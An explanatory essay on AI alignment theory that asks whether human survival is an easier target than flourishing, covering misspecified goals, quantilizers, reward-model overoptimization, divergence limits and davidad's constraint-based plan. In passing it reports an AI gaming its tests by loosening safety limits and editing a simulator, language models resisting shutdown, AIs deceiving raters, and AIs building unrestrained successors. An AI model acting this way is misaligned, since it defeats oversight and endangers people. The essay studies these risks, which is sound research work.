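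This formula gives survival a large advantage. Suppose people survive in 300 of 1,000 possible states, while flourishing, which comes in degrees, is perfect in only 3. A goal that is catastrophic for survival must contain at least 301 mistakes, but one that is catastrophic for flourishing needs only 4. (The formula doesn't always hold for values with just two levels, such as survival, but it does when the levels are 0 and 1.) The researchers could therefore rule out certain extinction even with mistakes in about 30% of states, but to rule out the worst result for flourishing they would have to keep mistakes below 0.4%.

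An AI can stay within the limit and still be unsafe, whether its goal is human survival or flourishing. Suppose the goal mistakenly gives a top score to one of the worst states, and a very powerful AI chooses at random among the states with top scores. With survival, the larger target, the bad state is one of 301, so the chance of extinction is about 0.3%. The chance of ending up in the bad state is much higher with flourishing, at 25%, because only 4 states have top scores.

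An AI that aimed only for survival would also waste most of what is possible. If the 3 perfect states are among the 300 in which people survive, it would reach a perfect one only 1% of the time, even if it made no mistakes.

### How the advantage can disappear

A finite list of states describes the world only crudely. In a second model, Cross and colleagues describe it with numbers that can vary smoothly, such as the positions of atoms in a box. True values and the AI's goal also vary smoothly, and each reaches 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere else. The test now ignores small errors and allows larger ones if they are rare enough.

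They prove that a catastrophic goal can always pass this test, however strict it is. Suppose the test ignores errors of up to 0.1. The proof starts with the true values and lowers every score above 0.95 to 0.95. This changes no score by more than 0.05, so the goal still passes. The proof then adds a narrow spike at the worst possible state, where the score rises to 1. If the spike is narrow enough, the test will almost never sample it. The full proof also makes a few other small changes. The worst state now has the highest score, so a sufficiently powerful AI will try to reach it.

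The size of the survival target no longer helps. In the world of 1,000 states, the AI's goal had to be wrong about all 300 states in which people live, and every error counted in the test. Here the goal can rate every good state slightly too low without penalty. If survival is a score that rises smoothly from 0, when everyone is dead, to 1, when everyone is secure, a goal could pass the test and still lead a powerful enough AI to kill everyone, even if people were secure in 99% of possible states.

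A much narrower spike takes only moderately more power to find. In a simplified version, one small region scores 1 and the rest of the world scores 0.95. If the region is a billionth of the world, a Boltzmann optimizer has an even chance of ending up there when *k* is about 414. If the region is a billion times smaller than that, the necessary power only doubles, to about 829. Making bad regions rarer would therefore give some protection against an AI of limited power, but not much against one whose power kept growing.

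These theorems prove that bad goals exist, not that training would produce them. In a companion post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), Winter Cross calls the goal with a spike "not particularly natural". Estimating how likely such goals are would require knowing the probability of each goal that training could produce. Assuming that simpler goals are more likely doesn't settle those probabilities, because how simple a goal looks depends on the language used to describe it. According to Cross, the choice of language can make catastrophe as likely or unlikely as you like.

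So survival may keep some of its advantage in practice, because a goal like the one in the proof has to be wrong in a very particular way to kill everyone, while many ordinary mistakes could make the future worse. This is a guess about training that the theorems neither support nor rule out.

A stricter test would exclude the worst goals by requiring the AI's score to be close to the true score in every possible state. No state could then score far above its true value, which fits Sienicki and Sienicki's limit on the loss a small error can cause. Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee this closeness, because a change in one tiny part of the world is enough to violate it.

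### Goals that count everything but weigh it wrongly

In Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the goal leaves out something important. Cross and colleagues also consider a goal that includes every feature people care about and always favors more of each, but trades them off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant with the goal of serving many meals and satisfying customers. With a fixed budget, it can buy better ingredients or make more meals. It might make as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing, even though its goal includes both.

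Their theorem concerns the *frontier*, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. If the frontier includes a state that is terrible by people's true values, some goal that counts every feature still leads to it, but if every state on the frontier is good, no such goal can lead to a bad one.

In the budget example, giving all 10 units to output is on the frontier, because nobody can spend more on people without spending less on output. Suppose the AI scores each division of the budget as

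score = output + 0.5 × survival + 0.3 × freedom

The AI places some value on people's lives, but for each unit it moves from output to survival, it loses 1 point and gains only 0.5. It therefore puts every unit into output, and everyone dies.

A fixed minimum works better here than a small weight. If the AI has to spend at least 1 unit on survival, it can't choose any of the deadly divisions, whatever the weights. A weight could also be enough if the first unit for survival were worth far more to the AI than later ones. Neither approach would secure flourishing, since the AI could still give people 1 unit for survival and nothing for freedom.

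### Why more capable systems can do more harm

An AI that knows nothing about its surroundings is unlikely to reach a terrible state except by accident. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies on the floor. A superintelligent robot with a randomly generated goal would do everything it could to achieve it, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. Marklund and colleagues conclude that this kind of catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence rather than incompetence.

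Marklund and colleagues also describe an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its goal rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Many outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading becomes dangerous, so the AI loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A less skilled AI would have trouble getting anyone to accept its code. Developers could fix these loopholes once they knew about them, but the researchers think there are too many possible ones to list in advance.

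The claim that incompetent systems are safe is partly an assumption. It is reasonable for a robot on the floor, but not for a system that can launch nuclear weapons, where a few random commands might cause a disaster. Even then, random commands would be unlikely to kill everyone. To do that, an AI would probably need to find the survivors or remake the planet, and both take skill.

### How much information a safe goal needs

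Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- *Contemporary value* is the best average result an AI could achieve by acting without any information about the world or about what people want. They think of it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.
- *Primordial value* is the best average result that a highly capable AI could achieve by pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want.

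They expect contemporary value to be much higher. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between the two.

Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a goal must contain to avoid catastrophe. It applies under these conditions:

1. The AI knows how the world works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected score.
2. People fix the goal in advance, and it scores only outcomes, not the AI's actions.
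3. The true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other outcome, so learning that one is good tells you nothing about the rest.
4. The true values are also independent of which outcomes the AI is able to bring about.

The goal must then contain at least this many bits:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ *p*) × [*v* log₂(*v* ÷ *b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*) ÷ (1 − *b*))]

Here *v* is the threshold for catastrophe, and *b* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The term *p* is the highest chance a capable AI would have of bringing about any single outcome if it tried.

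The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to pick out one good outcome. Dividing by *p* accounts for not knowing in advance which outcomes will be possible, and it makes the total much larger. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the goal must specify about a million good outcomes for the AI to expect to find one it can reach.

Marklund and colleagues think the total would be impossibly large in practice. For an AI that manages software, one outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and test results. Describing that record might take terabytes, so identifying millions or billions of such outcomes would be hopeless.

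To compare the two targets, we can use a simplified version of their model in which every outcome is either good or bad. Suppose again that people survive in one outcome in a thousand and flourish in one in a billion, and let *b* be the share for each target. If the AI has to succeed 90% of the time, the part in brackets is about 8.5 bits for survival and 26.4 for flourishing. With *p* at one in a million, the goal must contain at least 8.5 million bits for survival and 26.4 million for flourishing. The survival target is a million times larger but still requires about a third as much information.

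With these numbers, neither requirement is impossible. Even the larger one is about 3 megabytes, far less than the text used to train a language model, though only some of that text concerns what people value. A requirement would be impossible if good outcomes were much rarer, or if the AI were much less likely to be able to reach any given one, but the theorem does not supply values for either quantity.

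The condition that outcomes have independent values is also unrealistic, especially for survival. Once you know that people need oxygen, you can rule out an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues address this with a version of the theorem in which outcomes belong to known groups, and all outcomes in a group have the same value. In this version, *p* depends on the AI's chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They doubt this helps much, because similar outcomes may tend to be possible or impossible together.

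That answer is plausible for detailed records of how some software behaved, but less so for survival. "People are alive" covers a vast range of outcomes, and a capable AI starting from today's world could almost certainly reach one of them. If the AI already had this concept, *p* would be close to 1, and the theorem would require very little information. This reasoning might apply less to flourishing, because nobody can say exactly which outcomes count as flourishing. The theorem gives only a minimum, though, so a low figure for survival would not prove that survival was easy to specify.

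### Whether their catastrophe means extinction

The threshold for catastrophe matches neither survival nor flourishing. Suppose, with invented values, that extinction is worth 0, survivors in a shelter 0.05, today's world 0.3, and comfortable lives arranged by AIs 0.5. Marklund and colleagues allow the threshold to be almost anywhere between the primordial value, which might be close to 0, and today's 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, herding everyone into shelters counts as a catastrophe even though people survive, but with a threshold of 0.02 it counts as safe.

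A future in which AIs arrange comfortable lives for people would not be a catastrophe at either threshold, because it would be better than the present. But it might be worth only half as much as the best possible future, or far less. A goal can therefore avoid catastrophe and still miss most of what flourishing requires.

The values are also those of whoever designs the system. For an electricity company, a catastrophe might be a long blackout that kills hardly anyone. To apply the theorem to human extinction, you would have to score outcomes only by whether people survive, as in the simplified comparison above, and then show that the theorem's conditions still hold.

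### What a limit on capability can achieve

Marklund and colleagues also have a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They add a penalty that keeps the AI close to its default behavior, which is the best it could do with no information. The mathematics is the same as for the Boltzmann optimizer, except that the AI now chooses among courses of action. The AI keeps to its default behavior when *k* is zero and pursues its goal with almost no restraint when *k* is very large.

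They prove that even if people can convey very little information about what they want, there is some goal and some value of *k* above zero for which the average result is better than contemporary value. The main condition is that the AI's default options sometimes differ in how good they really are, so that a little information can help it choose among them. This supports the view that an AI with a flawed goal could be useful if it did not pursue the goal too hard. Cross and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options.

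However, the theorem does not establish how large the improvement would be or how to find the right limit. The proof shows only that the average starts to rise as *k* increases from zero, so the guaranteed gain could be very small. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable goal exists, so a given goal may not work.

A better average does not guarantee survival either. Suppose today's world is worth 0.5, extinction is worth 0, and a restrained AI offers a 95% chance of a world worth 0.8 and a 5% chance of extinction. The average is 0.76, so the AI is an improvement by this measure. People who wanted above all to survive would have to set a stricter limit or rule out extinction some other way.

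## Limits on how hard a goal is pursued

Soft optimization limits how thoroughly an AI searches for high-scoring plans, which makes it less likely to find the few that score highly only because its goal contains a mistake. Using it requires choosing a limit that leaves the AI useful and working out what that limit guarantees.

### Measuring optimization against a baseline

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures optimization pressure in bits, where finding the best of 2ⁿ equally likely options counts as *n* bits. The result depends on what you think would happen without the agent. Producing a particular 30-character sentence takes about 143 bits if the alternative is random typing on 27 keys, but far fewer if the alternative is what a competent English speaker would type. Similarly, 23 bits on top of random twitching would not get a robot across a room, but 23 bits on top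 of skilled human behavior could be formidable.

One commenter objected that this measure ignores how many attempts an agent makes, so a lucky guess counts the same as a long search. The omission matters for judging how clever the agent is, but less for safety, where the worry is how far the result departs from normal.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a kind of agent called a *quantilizer*. It works in three steps:

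1. Start with a range of ordinary plans, weighted by how likely a person would be to choose each one.
2. Rank the plans by the AI's goal.
3. Keep the top fraction *q* of them and pick one at random, using the same weights.

If *q* is 1, the AI imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring plan that a person might conceivably choose. For values in between, it applies about log₂(1/*q*) bits of optimization pressure.

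Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* under ordinary behavior and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The plans that the AI keeps make up a fraction *q* of ordinary behavior, so their probabilities rise by a factor of 1/*q* and all the others fall to zero. No plan can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If each plan has some cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, then

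expected cost = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

An AI that picks from the top 10% of plans can do at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as ordinary behavior, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

The main attraction of a quantilizer is that its guarantee covers harms its designers never thought of, whereas a maximizer drives the features missing from its goal to their lowest levels.

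### Survival at 23 bits and flourishing at 40

The same inequality also limits how much good a quantilizer can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a billion ordinary plans kills everyone and one in a trillion leads to flourishing.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Bits | Highest possible risk of extinction | Highest possible chance of flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
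| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 23 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | No guarantee | 0.1% |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 | No guarantee | 100% |

If people will accept a 1% risk of extinction, they can let the AI apply about 23 bits of optimization. Its chance of finding a flourishing plan is then at most 1 in 100,000, even if its goal ranks all such plans at the top. Finding one reliably takes 40 bits, but at 30 bits the guarantee no longer limits the risk of extinction.

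A quantilizer can protect what ordinary behavior already preserves, such as human survival, but it can't produce something that ordinary behavior almost never achieves.

The extinction column shows the worst case, in which the AI's goal favors every lethal plan. If the goal were unrelated to whether a plan was lethal, the risk would stay at about one in a billion for any value of *q*. But a goal that rewards gathering resources might strongly favor lethal plans, and the designers may not know which kind of goal their AI has.

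People could also pursue flourishing without a single plan, by using limited AIs for many separate tasks, such as curing diseases, and deciding for themselves what to do next. The AIs would then only have to leave people alive and in control, which is much closer to what a quantilizer can guarantee. However, this means using the AIs repeatedly.

### Many decisions in a row

At a 1% risk per decision, the chance that at least one of 100 independent decisions kills everyone could be as high as 63%. To keep the total risk across those 100 decisions to 1%, the designers could allow only about 17 bits per decision. With a million decisions they could allow about 3 bits, and with 10 million they could allow none, because ordinary behavior alone would bring the total risk to 1%.

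The problem is worse when a disaster takes several steps. If it requires five unusual actions in a row, each of which a person would take 1% of the time, a person would complete the sequence about once in 10 billion attempts. An AI that chose each action from the top 1% could complete it every time without breaking its limit.

One remedy is to apply the limit to whole plans instead of single actions, so that the guarantee covers the entire sequence. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions in a finite Markov decision process. It shows that an algorithm can find the right policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so the task is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But real environments are far too large for such algorithms, and a real AI has to respond to events as it goes. It could build a plan one action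 at a time if it knew how likely each action was given all the earlier ones, but approximating those probabilities might allow a bizarre plan made up of normal actions.

### Whether ordinary behavior is safe enough

The guaranteed upper limit on risk is a multiple of the risk that ordinary behavior carries. If one in a million ordinary plans were lethal instead of one in a billion, the limit of 23 bits would guarantee nothing. You can't find out which figure is right by simple observation, because you would have to watch about 3 billion plans without seeing a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion.

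The AI also has to learn a model of ordinary behavior from examples, and a small error in that model could defeat the limit. If the model wrongly gives a lethal plan a probability of one in 10 million, an AI that keeps the top 10-millionth of plans might choose it every time. Designers would therefore have to model the rarest behavior accurately, even though they have the fewest examples of it.

Ordinary human behavior is also safe partly because people have limited abilities. A person who tries to design a dangerous virus will probably fail, but an AI that imitated the attempt with more skill might succeed. Its designers therefore have to judge plans by what would happen if the AI carried them out.

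### Building an agent without limits

An AI designed to limit how hard it pursues a goal might build another AI without that limit. This is a serious problem for a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any plan scoring above some threshold, because building a maximizer can be a very effective way to pass the threshold. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this problem if its model of ordinary behavior assigns a very low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer.

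But *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own limits when it improves itself or builds other agents. AI researchers also routinely train more capable systems, so an AI that imitated them would treat building a powerful optimizer as a normal plan. The designers would have to remove such plans from the range of ordinary behavior or penalize the AI for gaining power.

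Training may also fail to produce a quantilizer. A limit on how the finished system chooses plans would not help much if the system had learned to do something else. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that errors in training prevent any system from perfectly satisfying the objective its developers chose, however well they specified it. It concludes that there should be a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI.

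### The temptation to loosen the limit

Users have a reason to lower *q*, since the AI will usually score better on its goal. *Embedded Agency* compares *q* to a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it but also raises the risk of failure, which may come suddenly. In the invented example, going from 23 bits to 27 raises the highest possible risk of extinction from 1% to about 10%. In daily use, nobody would notice the added risk. A company whose competitors had already made the change would be under pressure to follow.

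This affects survival more than flourishing, because no one could correct the mistake if everyone died at once. A society that gradually became worse to live in might realize that it had pursued the goal too hard and ease off.

### Hidden harms and hidden benefits

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. It splits an action's true value into the part that the AI's goal measures and a hidden part that the goal leaves out. The designers know only that people who demonstrate the task do reasonably well on the hidden part, on average.

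Quantilization gives the best guarantee if the value the goal leaves out has an upper limit, as it does when the goal can overlook harms but not benefits. If the goal can also overlook benefits of any size, the guarantee disappears. For example, half of all ordinary plans might have a hidden benefit worth 100 and the other half a hidden harm worth 100, for an average of zero. If the AI keeps half the plans, it might keep only the harmful ones and lose 100 every time.

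Human extinction fits the favorable case fairly well, because ordinary plans almost never cause it. Flourishing fits less well, because much of what makes ordinary life good may go unmeasured, such as the friendships people form at work, and these unmeasured benefits could hide harms that a quantilizer would then select.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks, with people demonstrating each one. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line, but the goal rewarded being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the goal rewarded leaning. In the third, a pinball game, the designer did not want the player to score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

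Systems trained to maximize the flawed goal scored well on it but badly on the real task. The car stayed on a hill, the robot fell over and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers did better than these maximizers on all three tasks. A quantilizer that kept the top 1% also clearly beat simple imitation of the demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where the method would be most useful.

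### Setting the limit from the reliability of the goal

Designers who don't know how dangerous ordinary plans are could choose *q* by measuring how accurate the AI's goal is. They would ask people to judge the true value of a sample of ordinary plans, then compare the judgments with the scores that the goal assigns. If the average error is at most *k* on ordinary plans, it is at most *k*/*q* on the plans a quantilizer chooses, by the same reasoning as for costs. So

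average true value ≥ average score − *k*/*q*

A smaller *q* raises the average score but also the possible error. The designers choose the value that maximizes the right-hand side. If scores on ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction *q* has an average score of 1 − *q*/2, and the best choice is *q* = √(2*k*).

| Average error (*k*) | Best fraction to keep (*q*) | Guaranteed average true value |
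|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.00005 | 1% | 0.99 |

The AI optimizes harder as its goal becomes more reliable, but only slowly. Making the goal 100 times as accurate justifies keeping a tenth as many plans, which is about 3 more bits of optimization. A more sophisticated version lets the AI's uncertainty vary from plan to plan, so that it avoids plans whose value it can't judge. The aim is a tool that helps people with limited tasks, such as research on alignment itself, rather than an AI that decides what happens to the world.

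This method suits survival better than flourishing. People can check whether they are still alive, and a goal that predicts survival correctly for nearly all ordinary plans has a tiny average error. But nobody can reliably judge how much a plan contributes to a flourishing future, so there may be no way to establish *k*.

Critics of the method have raised several objections:

- It limits the damage from a flawed goal but does not remove it. The AI will still tend to choose plans that its goal overrates.
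- People will want to exceed the limit. A limit that comes from a calculation may be harder to dismiss than one that somebody picked by hand, but nothing enforces it.
- Almost any way of restraining an AI is the best response to some assumption about what might go wrong. The important question is whether the assumptions behind this one match the real dangers.
- If the AI can keep asking people for feedback, it may become certain about its goal and stop holding back. It might also discover that the surest way to get good ratings is to deceive the people who give them.

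The last objection does not apply if the AI's uncertainty stays fixed after the AI is deployed. But then it can't learn from its mistakes unless someone retrains it.

Another critic argued that modest goals can also lead to conflict. An AI whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips might still eliminate the people who could switch it off. This objection is strong against satisficers but weaker against quantilizers, because attacking humanity is very rare in ordinary behavior and a quantilizer can make it at most 1/*q* times more common.

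### Stopping when things get worse

A quantilizer's designers set its limit in advance. Under Neth's stopping rule, *chill optimization*, people instead optimize a proxy until things get worse, then look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling, not its exact amount. Neth accepts that this might never lead to the best possible outcome. It might not even improve on the starting point, since things could get worse immediately.

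Delays in seeing an AI's effects are a particular problem. Imagine that an AI's work makes the world better by 1 point a year for 10 years and then worse by 3 points a year, and that people see the effects 5 years late. By the time they notice the decline, the world will have gone from 10 points above its starting level to 5 below.

Stopping is a reasonable way to protect things that decline gradually and can recover, including much of what people would want in a flourishing future. It can protect survival only if some warning comes before anyone dies.

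It also depends on the AI accepting shutdown. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting an AI to accept shutdown is probably easier than constructing the ideal proxy for every situation. If he is right, developers need to make one behavior reliable instead of describing everything people value.

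### Measuring when more optimization starts to hurt

Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, so researchers can use it to study what happens as optimization increases.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They optimized against these proxies using *best-of-n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

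With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. The researchers measured optimization by *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-*n*, the gold score closely followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, about 14 bits of divergence. According to the formula, all the improvement disappears at four times the divergence that gives the highest score. If the score peaked at 9 bits, for example, the answers at 36 bits would be no better than the original ones.

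Larger reward models and more data gave better results. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make the score peak much earlier. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than the other method to get similar results, so a limit on divergence that is safe for one method could be too strict or too loose for the other.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the limit should depend on the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that optimization could achieve on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

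Their theory predicts that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on divergence. The dependence on *M* fitted the results well, explaining 95–99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, a formula using log *M* without the square root fitted about equally well. Both did much better than a formula in which improvement was proportional to the amount of data, which explained only 57% of the variation in one comparison.

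If the theory is right, the limit on divergence should grow with the logarithm of the data, by about one bit each time the number of comparisons doubles. Going from 23 bits to 40, as in the invented example, would take roughly 100,000 times as much data.

These experiments measure the quality of answers, so a low score means an unhelpful reply, not a disaster. Aouad and colleagues' theory also assumes that the values of answers follow a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare, so it would not apply to a world where a few options are catastrophically worse than the rest.

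### Limits that hold only on average

AI developers commonly restrain a model by penalizing KL divergence, and Marklund and colleagues use the same kind of penalty to cap an AI's capability. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

A limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a quantilizer's limit, because it applies to the average rather than to each plan. For example, an AI might behave ordinarily 99% of the time but choose a plan that kills everyone the other 1%, when ordinary behavior would include such a plan once in a billion times. Its KL divergence from ordinary behavior would be only about 0.2 bits. It would take 23 bits for a quantilizer to create the same risk.

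An AI would behave like this only if its goal gave the lethal plan an enormous score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) studies this possibility for reward errors that are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A model can then get a very high average reward while barely departing from its original behavior, and without becoming any more useful. Kwa and colleagues do not think training would necessarily produce such a model, and they note that developers can prevent the problem by capping the reward.

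Developers could also limit a different measure of divergence, *Rényi divergence*, which gives more weight to large changes in probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this also limits the average reward, provided that extreme rewards become rare quickly enough. By one common version of this measure, the AI that kills everyone 1% of the time has a divergence of about 17 bits instead of 0.2, so a modest limit would rule it out.

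For survival, the kind of limit matters as much as its size. A developer who reports that a model has moved only a fraction of a bit from its original behavior has not shown that the risk of a rare disaster is still low.

### Whether language models keep to limited goals

Another approach is to give an AI a goal it can fully achieve, such as keeping a room at a certain temperature. This works only if the AI keeps treating the goal as limited.

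*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models limit how hard they pursue a goal, using simple simulations that ran for many steps. In some, a model had to keep a quantity near a healthy level, as an animal does with food or water. In others, it had to use a resource without exhausting it, or balance several objectives with diminishing returns.

The models seemed to understand these tasks and often did well at first. They succeeded until the end in some runs, but in others they began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the rest, and they usually did not recover. These failures were most common when a model had several objectives to balance.

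The simulations were very simple, and the behavior may have an ordinary cause, such as the model copying the pattern of its own recent moves. But the cause would make little difference to people who depended on the AI to keep their air breathable. A short test would miss the problem, because the failures came after a period of good behavior. If people's survival depends on an AI's goals staying limited, developers would need to test the AI for about as long as they plan to use it, or have a separate system that stops it when it goes too far.

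## Whether a few constraints are enough to keep people alive

A *constraint* is a limit that an AI must not cross, as opposed to a quantity it tries to increase. Two constraints might be enough for human survival: do not kill people, and do not destroy what they live on. Nobody would have to settle how many people there should be, or whether pleasure matters more than achievement. People with very different ideals already agree that murder is wrong, and criminal law works without a theory of the good life. In the earlier budget example, one such limit was enough to change the outcome from extinction to survival.

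This argument could be right even if human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, because it doesn't promise a good future.

### A short list that people can understand

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, describes a research plan based on this idea. People and AI assistants would first write a mathematical model of the world that human experts fully understand. Another system would search for a policy that works well in the model. Before anyone used the policy, a checker would have to prove that it was very likely to stay within certain limits.

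The plan depends on what davidad calls the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means having to do with what is required or forbidden). According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features with these properties:

1. Each feature gives every finite history of the modeled world a score of zero or less.
2. People can understand the features.
3. If all the scores are near zero, we can be reasonably confident that humanity will very probably avoid an existential catastrophe.
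4. Technology that is within reach of science could, with high probability, bring all the scores to zero.

For example, one feature might score a history at zero if the AI kills nobody and at −3 if it kills three people.

davidad finds it plausible that a suitable property, *Q*, lies in the "vast moral gulf" between two others:

everything humanity would endorse on reflection ⇒ *Q* ⇒ do not kill everyone

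A future that satisfied all of humanity's considered principles would satisfy *Q*, and any future that satisfied *Q* would have survivors. Neither implication holds in reverse, so *Q* is an easier target than flourishing and a harder one than survival. *Q* would limit some of the worst harms and guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before. It would rule out herding people into a shelter, but it would still allow AIs to make all the important decisions.

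davidad has compared this to protecting someone's hearing, which you can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels even if you know nothing about music. The plan does not guarantee a good future, just as a limit on volume does not guarantee a good concert. He intends the system as a stopgap that might run for some decades while people work on more ambitious kinds of alignment. He thinks relying on it forever would waste most of what the future could hold.

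People are bad at checking formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. davidad hopes that the right concepts will have compact descriptions. He also points to Google's codebase, which has billions of lines, each reviewed by at least three people. AI assistants could help too, though he warns that reading their explanations is no substitute for understanding the formal text.

He expects that if any part of the plan were impossible, people would find out before using it, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for some parts, such as the model, because if nobody can build it, there is nothing to run. It is less convincing for the list of limits, because a list that left out something vital could look complete, and the checker would approve any policy that satisfied it. The plan includes AI services that look for histories that satisfy the current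 list but that people would hate. These services would help only if they were about as good at finding loopholes as the system that searches for policies.

### Boundaries around living things

davidad is optimistic largely because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on *boundaries*. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines a living system as a part of the world with this structure:

1. A boundary separates the system's interior from its environment, at least approximately.
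2. Some features of the boundary carry influence inward, as perceptions do, and others carry it outward, as actions do.
3. The interior and the boundary together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going.

A cell's membrane is a boundary in this sense, and so is a country's border. Critch measures how well a boundary holds by its *infiltration*, which is how much the environment affects the system without going through its perceptions:

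infiltration = *I*(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

Here *V* is the interior, *A* the actions, *P* the perceptions and *E* the environment. The primes mark the next moment in time, and *I* is the number of bits you learn about one thing from another, given what you already know. Suppose a machine flips a coin to decide whether to inject someone with a drug. If the person has no warning, seeing the coin would tell you one bit about what will happen inside their body, so the infiltration is one bit. If the machine shows them the coin and lets them choose what to do, the coin affects them only through their senses, and the infiltration is zero.

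Crossing a boundary does not always violate it. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms called Alex and Bailey open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey opened its membrane through its own decision process, Alex has not violated Bailey's boundary. Similarly, a surgeon who operates with a patient's consent does not violate the patient's boundary.

Critch speculates that groups of living systems tend to develop shared rules for respecting boundaries, and he suspects that someone could prove a theorem about this. His definition of a boundary uses only information and causation, so agents with very different tastes could agree on whether one of them had violated another's. If he is right, an AI might need much less information to learn these rules than to learn what makes a human life go well.

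Boundaries would protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because it starts inside the body, and davidad accepts that his system might not cure it. An AI could also leave people's bodies alone but make their surroundings unlivable. Critch's condition for this is that the environment must stay hospitable enough for the system to continue. Together, the two conditions roughly correspond to not killing people and not destroying what they live on.

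Several problems remain. Bacteria and companies have boundaries too, so someone still has to tell the AI whose boundaries matter most. People also move, so if the model describes small regions of space, the regions that separate a person from their surroundings change when the person crosses the room. And persuasion works through the senses, so an AI that talked everyone into handing over their decisions might cause no infiltration. People would survive, but they would have lost control of the future.

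### Limits that an AI can finish meeting

An AI with a rule against killing complies fully as long as it kills nobody. It gains nothing by doing more, unlike an AI that tries to maximize the number of living people, which is never finished. davidad's features work like the rule, because no history can score above zero.

An AI can often satisfy a constraint by doing nothing. Doing nothing kills nobody, for example, so an AI that is unsure whether a plan is lethal can usually drop it. An AI that aims for human flourishing can't fall back on inaction in this way.

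Marklund and colleagues distinguish between objectives that judge outcomes and objectives that judge actions, such as imitating what people do. Their theorem about how much information a safe goal needs applies only to the first type, so it doesn't show that a rule about actions would need an impossible amount of information. They also explain why developers want AIs to pursue outcomes. You can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, whereas an AI that only imitates people will have trouble doing more than people already can. Developers will therefore probably want to combine an outcome goal with some limits, and the AI will have a reason to test those limits whenever they get in the way of the goal.

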